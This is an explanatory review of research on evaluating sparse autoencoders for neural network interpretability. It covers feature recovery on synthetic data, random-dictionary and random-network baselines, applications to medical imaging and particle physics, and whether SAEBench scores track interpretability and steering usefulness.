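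The SAEs mostly recovered the most frequent features, so their results look worse when each feature counts once than when features are weighted by how often they occur. An SAE that found exactly the most frequent 8% of features would cover a little over half of all occurrences, and one that found exactly the top 43% would cover about 99%. By that measure, TopK missed very little, even though more than half of the features have no matching atom. The other three designs missed features that account for almost half of all occurrences and must have rebuilt them from mixtures of atoms.

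TopK, a standard SAE, recovered the features from the data with equal frequencies. Those data therefore evidently contain enough information to identify the features, and the other designs failed because of how they select atoms and train. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's fixed number of atoms leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK also did far better than a ReLU SAE in the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, so its advantage on independent features isn't confined to one experiment. The three designs that reconstructed the data well without recovering the features still show that good reconstruction isn't enough to establish that the atoms are right, but TopK's success contradicts the stronger claim that SAEs can't recover features from crowded data.

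Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artefact of the simplified data because, on real activations, dictionaries with random parts score nearly as well as trained TopK dictionaries on the usual benchmarks. That argument is weak. Those benchmarks don't measure whether atoms match true features, and the paper itself concludes that they can't certify a match, so TopK might recover many features on real activations or hardly any.

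The data may also be harder to encode than they seem. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 20 features of strength 1 together add noise of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$ to an atom's reading. If an encoder used the true directions to measure which features were present, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would read above 1 by chance, twice the number present. A learned encoder can do somewhat better, but the true dictionary might still reconstruct these activations poorly with a one-step encoder, in which case training for low error would do little to favor it. Measuring the true dictionary's error, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did for 50 features, would help settle this.

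### Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs

Features in the 3,200-feature data are independent, unlike real concepts. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger model with more realistic relationships between features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A few features are common, most are rare, and an average input contains 34. Some features tend to occur together. About two-thirds of all features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can be present only if its more general parent is. Siblings in a tree exclude each other, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The SAEs have only 4,096 atoms because the researchers expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer atoms than the model has features.

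The two designs that did best at opposite tasks both change how an SAE builds its reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times with progressively larger parts of its dictionary. Here it uses the first 128 atoms, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 4,096. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ atoms, the training loss is

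$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2.$$

This encourages general features to come first and discourages absorption. In the dog example, suppose the first group contains only the "dog" atom. If that atom is inactive on labradors, the first reconstruction misses the whole activation, with a squared error of 2. If the atom is active, the error is 1. The loss is therefore lower when the "dog" atom responds to all dogs, and a later atom can add what is specific to labradors.

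Only one of the four terms measures the complete reconstruction, so the final error is likely to be higher than if training had minimised that term alone. A small group is also a narrow dictionary, so minimising its error can still mix correlated features in one atom. If half the dogs are labradors, the single atom with the lowest error tilts about 32° from the dog direction towards the labrador direction.

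A matching-pursuit SAE selects atoms one at a time, without a separate encoder. It finds the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. A standard encoder scores all atoms at once, so several overlapping atoms can respond to the same part of an activation. Matching pursuit avoids this by subtracting each atom's contribution before selecting the next.

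A code can have low error and still be wrong. The activation (3.8, 2.4) contains the running example's atoms, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with strengths 2 and 3. Its inner products with them are 3.8 and 4.2, so matching pursuit chooses the second atom first and gives it a coefficient of 4.2. The remainder is (1.28, −0.96), and the first atom gets a coefficient of 1.28. After these two steps, the squared error is under 5% of the activation's squared length, but the code is (1.28, 4.2) instead of (2, 3).

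Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained these designs, along with ℓ1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs for each setting. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, both in direction and in firing, with an F1 of about 0.88 at their best setting, but they explained little of the variance compared with the other designs. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but were among the worst at matching the true features in both respects. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fell between these two on all three measures.

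To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. More overlap reduced the explained variance for the other designs, but matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance as overlap grew, even as their match to the true features got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the more flexible search uses accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error.

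Matching pursuit depends less on the dictionary having learned the features when activations have fewer dimensions, because some atom is more likely to point roughly the right way by chance. By a rough calculation, 25 steps with 4,096 random atoms would account for more than half of a random activation's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than a fifth in 1,536.

The activations contain much more information about the features than the SAEs extract. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using the true labels, and reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the classifiers had labels and individually tuned thresholds. But it rules out the explanation that the SAEs did worse because the activations lacked the information needed to identify the features.

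In the benchmark, raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision, so the best value depends partly on which mistakes matter more. An L0 of about 25 suited most of the designs, although the true value is 34. The lower value probably worked because a dictionary with atoms for only some of the features should have fewer atoms active. If so, the right L0 also depends on the dictionary's width.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAE designs on the same artificial model and got a different ranking. They measured each true feature's similarity to its closest atom, without requiring one-to-one matches. The table gives results for L0 values of 20 / 100.

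| Design | Explained variance | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 / 0.947 | 0.644 / 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 / 0.889 | 0.441 / 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 / 0.891 | 0.322 / 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 / 0.840 | 0.309 / 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here, and TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test, came first. The two studies used different training settings and different measures, so the Matryoshka design's advantage may depend on either. At an L0 of 20, the four designs rank in the same order by explained variance as by similarity to the true features, so someone choosing among them by error alone would have picked the best one. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as confirming that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery. The results do show this in absolute terms, since BatchTopK explains 80% of the variance with an average similarity of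 only 0.32.

### The objection that real features may not be directions

In all of these experiments, the activations are sums of directions, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. A language model may represent some concepts in another form, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. A dictionary that fails on artificial data might therefore do better or worse on a real network because of structure that the artificial data lacks.

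Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that artificial data are a best case. SAEs assume that features are linear, so a design that fails even when this assumption is true is unlikely to work on a language model. They add that people often explain the disappointing results of SAEs on language models by suggesting that the assumption is false. Since SAEs also fail when it is true, they attribute the problem to how SAEs are designed and trained.

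The reply is partly convincing. The experiments show that SAEs can fail even when all features are linear, but they can't rule out that non-linear features cause further trouble in real networks. Artificial data also aren't the best case in every respect, because their feature directions are random or optimised only to be roughly perpendicular. A network can learn to arrange its features so that they interfere less, as Elhage and colleagues' tiny networks did, and an SAE could conceivably recover features more easily from such an arrangement than from a random one.

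Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess how many features to include and how strongly to correlate them. They estimate that their model has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in a network the size of Gemma-2-2b, but no one knows whether that number is realistic. When they changed the correlations, the frequencies or the depth of the trees, Matryoshka SAEs still matched the features best and matching-pursuit SAEs still had the lowest error. But when they made the strength of each feature vary much more from input to input, the basic ℓ1 SAE matched the features' directions better than any other design. A ranking of designs on artificial data therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check against a real network.

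## Comparisons with random baselines

Because nobody can compare a dictionary's atoms with the true features of a real network, researchers test scores against random baselines. If a high score shows that a dictionary has learned meaningful features, the score should drop when something stops the dictionary from learning, or when the network contains nothing meaningful to learn. Some researchers test the first case by keeping the trained network and randomising part of the dictionary. Others test the second by randomising the network and training an ordinary SAE on its activations.

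Random dictionaries and random networks test different claims. If a random dictionary scores well on a trained network, then a dictionary can get a good score without having the right atoms. An ordinary SAE that scores well on a random network may have described that network correctly, so this result shows only that a good score isn't evidence that the features came from the network's training.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

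In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues followed their tests on artificial data with three baselines for language models. Each starts as an SAE with random weights and limits what training can change:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random directions and the encoder learns freely.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder keeps its random directions, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the atoms.
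- With a soft-frozen decoder, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text and L0 values from 80 to 320. The dictionaries had 73,728 atoms for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

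The comparison used four scores: explained variance, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For automated interpretability, one language model described an atom from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to tell 50 activating texts from 50 others. Sparse probing measured how well the best atom for a concept detected it. Causal editing measured whether changing coefficients could alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

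The baselines nearly match ordinary SAEs, with an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85, interpretability of 0.87 against 0.90, probing accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72 and causal editing of 0.73 against 0.72. These figures use whichever baseline scored best on each measure. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
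|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline comes close to the ordinary SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder is the best baseline on reconstruction and causal editing, but its reconstructions have 45% more squared error than the ordinary SAE's. The frozen decoder is the best on probing, but it has almost three times the ordinary SAE's error. Its random atoms follow the covariance of real activations, so they contain some information about the network. With uniformly random directions, explained variance drops to 0.430.

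Across both architectures and all three layers, ordinary SAEs scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing accuracy in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With only three runs of each dictionary, some of the non-significant differences may be real.

### What each baseline blocks

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when an atom is active and how strongly. The encoder decides both, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn what these scores measure. Chanin showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the atoms of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each coefficient multiplied the wrong atom. Probing accuracy with five atoms went from 0.858 to 0.857, and interpretability stayed at 0.790. Only scores that use the atoms themselves fell substantially. Causal editing, for example, dropped from 0.697 to 0.290.

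The frozen encoder is a stricter test of interpretability and probing, and it scored lower on both. Only about 30% of the atoms in the BatchTopK version had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90. Probing accuracy fell less. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the frozen encoder's 0.638 retains about 62% of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of atoms, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the benchmark selects those.

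The frozen decoder is the natural test for reconstruction, and explained variance clearly passes because it drops from 0.85 to 0.57 or less when the decoder is frozen. But a random dictionary can still explain about half the variance, so a moderate value alone is little evidence that the features were learned.

The causal editing results are harder to interpret because the score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, and one Llama baseline that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485. The baselines came close to the ordinary SAEs on these layers mostly because the ordinary SAEs failed to edit facts. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because the frozen decoder lost most of the ordinary SAE's advantage there.

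Chanin also tested an untrained dictionary with a random encoder and random atoms. A single threshold gave it an L0 of about 125, the same as the trained SAE.

| Score | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, five atoms | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.291 |

The random dictionary scored lower on these and on the three other benchmarks in the test. So the benchmarks can detect a complete absence of learning, but a random dictionary still scores high on some of them. A reader who doesn't know that it reaches 0.744 on probing could mistake that score for a weak but real success.

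### How much a soft-frozen atom can learn

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, so it matters how much learning it prevents. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that an ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, when most atoms were still close to their starting directions. Its explained variance at the end of training was 0.86. They suspect that SAEs mostly make efficient use of nearly random atoms, and they describe the movement the limit allows as very small.

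The geometry suggests otherwise. Let $r$ be an atom's random starting direction, with length 1. An atom of length 1 at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely among the remaining 2,303 dimensions of Gemma's activations. If $u$ points along a true feature, the atom has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has one of about 0.02.

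Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any atom is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but not a partial one. Several partial matches can also work together. Suppose $k$ atoms share the same $u$ but have unrelated random parts. Their learned parts add up, while their random parts partly cancel, so the best multiple of their sum explains a share of about

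$$\frac{0.36\,k}{0.36\,k + 0.64}$$

of the feature's squared length. The share is 36% for one atom, 69% for four and 85% for ten. Nobody has shown that soft-frozen SAEs use their atoms this way, but the constraint allows it.

The paper's test of stricter limits shows how much the atoms' movement matters. The table also includes the SAE with uniformly random frozen atoms, which corresponds to a limit of 1.

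| Minimum cosine | Length of learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Even a learned part of length 0.31 closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between frozen and ordinary atoms, and 75% of the gap in causal editing. The soft-frozen SAE's success is therefore poor evidence that random directions are enough. It does show that atoms confined to within 37° of a random direction can score well on causal editing.

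Another way to compare free and soft-frozen atoms is to remove one atom's contribution and measure how much the language model's predictions change. The result depends heavily on the token chosen for the measurement. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same random start, including one with free atoms and two with soft-frozen atoms. Researchers usually measure an atom's effect at the token where it is most active, but on Gemma-2-2B that token was the same in any two of the six SAEs for only 13.9% of atoms. When Noël measured each SAE at its own tokens, differences between the SAEs in how much particular atoms mattered made up 7.6% of the variance. Measuring all six at the same tokens practically eliminated these differences. A gap between free and soft-frozen atoms on such a test could therefore come from the choice of tokens.

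Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train all three baselines and report the gap for each score. Although "match" overstates their findings, this recommendation seems right, because an accuracy of 0.72 means less when the random baseline gets 0.64 than when it gets 0.50.

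### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAE alone and randomised the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs with 32 active atoms on 100 million tokens. Besides the trained models, they tested four variants:

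- the model's original weights, from before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred.

To measure interpretability, a language model described each atom and then judged whether marks in a text surrounded the tokens that activated it. In the larger Pythia models, the scores for the three random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the control with inconsistent token vectors scored near chance. Explained variance, the cosine similarity of reconstructions and a second interpretability test also failed to separate trained from random networks reliably. In the smallest models, the random networks did score lower on interpretability, as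 Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

Loss recovered is no help here, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

One measure did separate them. For each atom, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$ in its top examples, and then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

The entropy is zero if the atom responds to a single token and higher if it responds to many. It rose with depth in trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. Only trained networks had atoms with both high entropy and high interpretability, meaning atoms that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

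One atom from an untrained network was active on "trainers", both for coaches at a tennis club and for running shoes. An atom from another random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and "Stark Raving Solutions". These atoms are easy to describe, but they respond to a string of letters rather than a concept. By contrast, an atom from the trained network responded to phrases about economic development.

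### Why random networks pass on structure

Text is already sparse before a network processes it. Each position contains one token out of tens of thousands, and a random network gives that token the same input vector every time. Suppose the inputs have the form $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code and the columns of $D$ are directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

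The directions change, but the sparse code stays the same. An SAE can therefore find atoms for individual tokens even if $W$ is random. The control with inconsistent vectors destroys this structure at the input, which explains its poor scores.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues used small random networks to test their effect. Sparse structure seemed to survive, and the networks made Gaussian noise somewhat easier to represent sparsely. The researchers left open whether preserving existing structure or adding new structure matters more in language models.

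The atoms may therefore describe the random network accurately, since token identity is one of the few things it represents. This limits the experiment as evidence against SAEs. It shows that an average interpretability score doesn't distinguish simple properties of the text from concepts learned in training, and Heap and colleagues claim no more than that.

Researchers made a similar point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One reply noted that single-token atoms are the easiest for a language model to describe, which may explain the similar scores. Another quoted the random-weights control from *Towards Monosemanticity*. In that control, Bricken and colleagues found many single-token atoms but couldn't make sense of most others, and they concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

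*SAEBench* includes a follow-up comparing SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same model at its initial random weights. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on interpretability but clearly higher on sparse probing. Some of the probing gap comes from the network itself, because probing the activations without an SAE gave 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The random model scored higher on one benchmark, which measures how selective the harm to a classifier is when atoms are removed. The researchers caution against comparing that score across models, since the classifiers start from very different accuracies.

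### Medical images and particle physics

Outside language, random networks give an even sharper contrast between reconstruction and usefulness. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of CT and MRI scans from a dataset of 909,873 images. The embeddings came from the biomedical network BiomedParse, the general-purpose network DINOv3, and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For each network, they trained SAEs in 32 configurations and tested how well the codes could classify anatomy, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

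| Network | R² of reconstructions | Classification from SAE codes | Classification from dense embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | about 0.82 at best | 0.907 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | about 0.85 at best | 0.912 |
| Random BiomedParse | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | – |

(The scores of 0.82 and 0.85 follow from the reported recovery of 90.2% and 93.0% of dense performance.)

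Some SAEs trained on the random network's embeddings reconstructed them better than any SAE reconstructed DINOv3's, yet their codes were far less useful. R² therefore can't show that a code contains anatomical information. The classification score can, but it mainly measures what the network represents. A PCA dictionary that keeps every component would preserve all the information in the embeddings and should separate the networks at least as well, even if none of its atoms were interpretable.

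Wesp and colleagues also measured how consistently an atom's top images showed the same organs. The random network scored 0.038–0.202, well below DINOv3's 0.356–0.714. But BiomedParse ranged from 0.036 to 0.394, so its worst configurations did no better than the random network.

Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, tested individual atoms instead. They studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. Their SAEs left 0.6–6.5% of the variance unexplained for the trained network and 0.6–3.7% for an untrained one. As a further control, they shuffled each coordinate of the real activations separately, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the relations between coordinates.

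For one layer, they measured how many atoms affected the network's output more than controls did, and how many followed known physical quantities more closely:

| Activations | Atoms with a causal effect | Atoms matching known quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 7.5% | 14.8% |
| Shuffled | 0.37% | 4.1% |
| Untrained network | 0.27% | 0.05% |

Both tests separate the trained network from the controls, but reconstruction doesn't. Stability across runs would have been misleading, because SAEs trained on shuffled activations often found the same atoms more reliably than SAEs trained on real ones. Conversely, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while atoms from different runs match barely better than those from random dictionaries.

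The evidence from the jet classifier applies to the atoms as a group. After correcting for the thousands of atoms tested, Neeraj and Sarkar could not certify any single atom as having a causal effect or matching a known quantity. Their first version of the causal test compared atoms with directions drawn uniformly at random, most of which barely affect this network's output. In that version, 58 results passed every criterion, but 9–63% of ordinary atoms passed when only about 5% should have passed by chance. They replaced these directions with random ones that follow the covariance of the activations, and added atoms from the shuffled control as a second comparison.

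## Whether better scores go with more interpretable and more useful features

A random baseline shows how high a dictionary can score after learning little or nothing. It doesn't help a researcher choose between two trained dictionaries. If one has lower error than the other at the same L0, are its atoms also easier to understand, or more useful? The broadest attempt to find out is *SAEBench*, which scores SAEs on loss recovered and seven other measures. Six of the seven matter here. (The other tests whether suppressing certain atoms makes a model forget dangerous biology but keep its other knowledge.)

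### Six other measures

In automated interpretability scoring, the language model judges whether an atom activates on each of 14 new texts, ten of them random. If an atom rarely fires, always answering "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.8 is only about nine percentage points above that baseline.

Sparse probing uses one or a few atoms to perform 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language. A probe that uses a single entry of the raw activation instead of an atom has an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

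The absorption score measures feature absorption for only one kind of concept, the first letter of a word. A classifier trained on activations gives the direction for each concept, for example "starts with S". The score is the share of the reconstruction along that direction contributed by atoms other than the main "S" atoms. If the main atoms contribute 3 and the others 1, the score is 0.25.

RAVEL is the causal-editing test from the previous section. For example, to make the model place Paris in Japan, it copies some of the coefficients for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris". A supervised method scored 0.87, which is a rough guide to what is attainable.

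Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it confuses profession with gender. The test removes the atoms most closely tied to gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is the 10-point gain divided by the original 35-point gap, or 0.29.

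Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classifiers, for example one per profession. Removing the atoms most relevant to one profession should lower the accuracy of only that profession's classifier, so the score is that drop minus the average drop for the other classifiers.

All of these except automated interpretability need labelled concepts, so they test only a small part of each dictionary.

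### Designs that reconstruct worse and score better

*SAEBench* trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 atoms and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and all were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

BatchTopK had the best trade-off curve for the widest dictionaries on Gemma at an L0 below 100. TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka followed in that order, then P-anneal (a ReLU SAE with a modified penalty) and the basic ReLU SAE. At an L0 between 100 and 500, all except P-anneal and the basic ReLU SAE were about equal.

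Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct each activation from nested parts of the dictionary, so they ranked only fifth on this curve. But at L0 values from 40 to 200, they scored best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). The researchers put their lead on absorption and SCR at 30–40%. Anyone choosing by error alone would have rejected them despite these results.

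The advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200. On Pythia-160M, there was no advantage on SCR, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test.

The basic ReLU SAE's results support using the trade-off curve as a criterion. It had the worst reconstruction and also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, although it was the best at one-atom probing at L0 values above 200. The designs in between were often hard to tell apart on anything but reconstruction. A large gap on the curve can therefore indicate a generally poor design, but a small gap, which is what most new designs offer, predicts little about the other measures.

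Even the ReLU result depended on how the SAEs were trained. The first version of *SAEBench* found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in newer designs, and concluded that the move to JumpReLU and TopK had made absorption significantly worse. With improved training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. *SAEBench* now attributes the original result to a high share of dead atoms.

### Width and L0

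Wider dictionaries reconstructed better and scored higher on automated interpretability in every design. But absorption got worse with width, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR also fell for most designs. The researchers found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have up to a million atoms.

Chanin's 2026 audit of these benchmarks, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives scores for two Gemma Scope dictionaries at the same layer, each averaged over five evaluations:

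| Measure | 16,000 atoms | 65,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| Sparse probing, one atom | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| TPP, 100 atoms removed | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| SCR, 10 atoms removed | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| SCR, 100 atoms removed | 0.347 | 0.364 |

This comparison uses only one dictionary of each width, and their L0 values may also differ. The two SCR rows suggest a fairly harmless explanation for part of the decline. A wide dictionary may divide gender information among more atoms, so removing ten leaves more of that information behind. Removing 100 works about as well in either dictionary. But *SAEBench* found that the decline persisted over a range of intervention sizes for several designs, and it suggests that splitting and absorption may both be involved.

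Training may also contribute, because the wider dictionaries probably needed more tokens but got the same number.

An atom can score well on automated interpretability and still fail to activate on many texts that contain its concept. The test mostly checks whether the description fits the texts that activate the atom, and ten random texts will seldom include one that fits the description but doesn't activate the atom. To test for such failures directly, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated an atom, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the atom.

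In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million atoms, 1,347 of the tested atoms had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts were fair tests, since human judges rated 79% of those that failed to activate the atom as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that activated it.

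Tian and colleagues also found that the average atom in wider dictionaries fired on a smaller share of similar texts. However, they had to exclude rare atoms and those that needed a long context. This removed 51% of atoms at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the averages at different widths describe different selections of atoms.

The measures also favour different L0 values. Lower L0 often helped automated interpretability, while higher L0 improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP and reduced absorption. Sparse probing and SCR tended to do best at intermediate values. *SAEBench* suggests 50–150 as a compromise, which is below the 200–250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated to be correct for the same layer of the same model.

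RAVEL and TPP scores were still better at L0 values above 400. This may be because a tight limit on L0 forces several concepts into one atom, as happened in the tests on artificial data. But SCR, which measures nearly the same thing as TPP, didn't show this pattern.

### Evidence for the two criteria

The criteria track interpretability better when researchers compare sparse dictionaries with very different methods. Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability by the correlation between an atom's real activity and the activity that a language model predicted from a description. They compared 150 atoms from each method at each layer of Pythia-70M. In the early layers, the sparse dictionaries scored far higher than individual neurons, random directions and PCA. They also beat independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the distribution of activity is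 as far from a bell curve as possible. The lead shrank in later layers. ICA had caught up by layer 4, and in the last layer the sparse dictionary was hardly better than the alternatives.

The scores were low. The first five atoms at layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The atom that scored 0.55 was for the letter W, and the language model described the one that scored −0.11 as "actions performed by a subject or object".

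A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of sparsity than the comparisons of PCA, K-means and NMF did. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences in which one person hands something to another. They replaced some of the coefficients with those from a sentence that named a different recipient, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the other sentence. They needed to replace fewer coefficients with a sparse dictionary than with PCA to get equally close. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the penalty seems to be responsible. But dictionaries trained with a stronger penalty could not bring the predictions as close, however many coefficients the researchers replaced, because their reconstructions were less accurate.

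This is good evidence that sparse dictionaries are better than dense ones, but much weaker evidence that lower error makes one sparse dictionary better than another. In the same study, smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, but their atoms were about as interpretable as those of larger ones.

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) made the more relevant comparison, between SAEs trained with different settings. They used activations from MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports, and correlated each atom's activity with diagnostic labels. SAEs with lower reconstruction error tended to have atoms that correlated more strongly with their best-matching label.

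The researchers also measured how specific each atom was. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between atom $i$ and label $j$, they computed

$$H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{|\rho_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{ik}|},$$

which is low when an atom correlates mainly with one label. SAEs with a better trade-off between error and sparsity generally had lower values, but below a certain L0 the values rose again. An atom that fires on very few images may simply not cover a whole diagnosis.

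Renzulli and colleagues plot these relationships without giving coefficients, and they call the two criteria useful but incomplete signals. Their chosen SAE improved modestly on MedCLIP's own neurons, with an average $H_i$ of 2.25 compared with 2.38. Descriptions identified the right images more than 70% of the time for 21 SAE atoms and two neurons, but the SAE had 16 times as many atoms as MedCLIP has neurons.

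### Interpretability and steering

An interpretable atom isn't necessarily useful. One proposed use is steering, adding a multiple of an atom to a language model's activations so that the model writes about the atom's concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs with 16,000 atoms each, covering three language models, five designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. A language model rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

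The researchers compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation between automated interpretability and steering was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

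| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each of these values comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the first is statistically significant. Their average is 0.17, and its confidence interval includes zero. Some of the overall association may therefore arise because L0 affects both scores.

Steering worked poorly for most atoms, with average scores of 0.13–0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues then kept only the atoms that changed the model's confidence in its next token the most, which raised the averages to 0.29–0.40. An SAE's interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.07) with its percentage gain from this selection. This doesn't support their conclusion that interpretability and usefulness diverge even more for the best steering atoms, because a percentage gain depends on the starting score. An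 SAE that already steers well can gain little and still be the best after selection.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

All these comparisons assume that the benchmark scores themselves mean something. Chanin's audit tested six of them in three ways.

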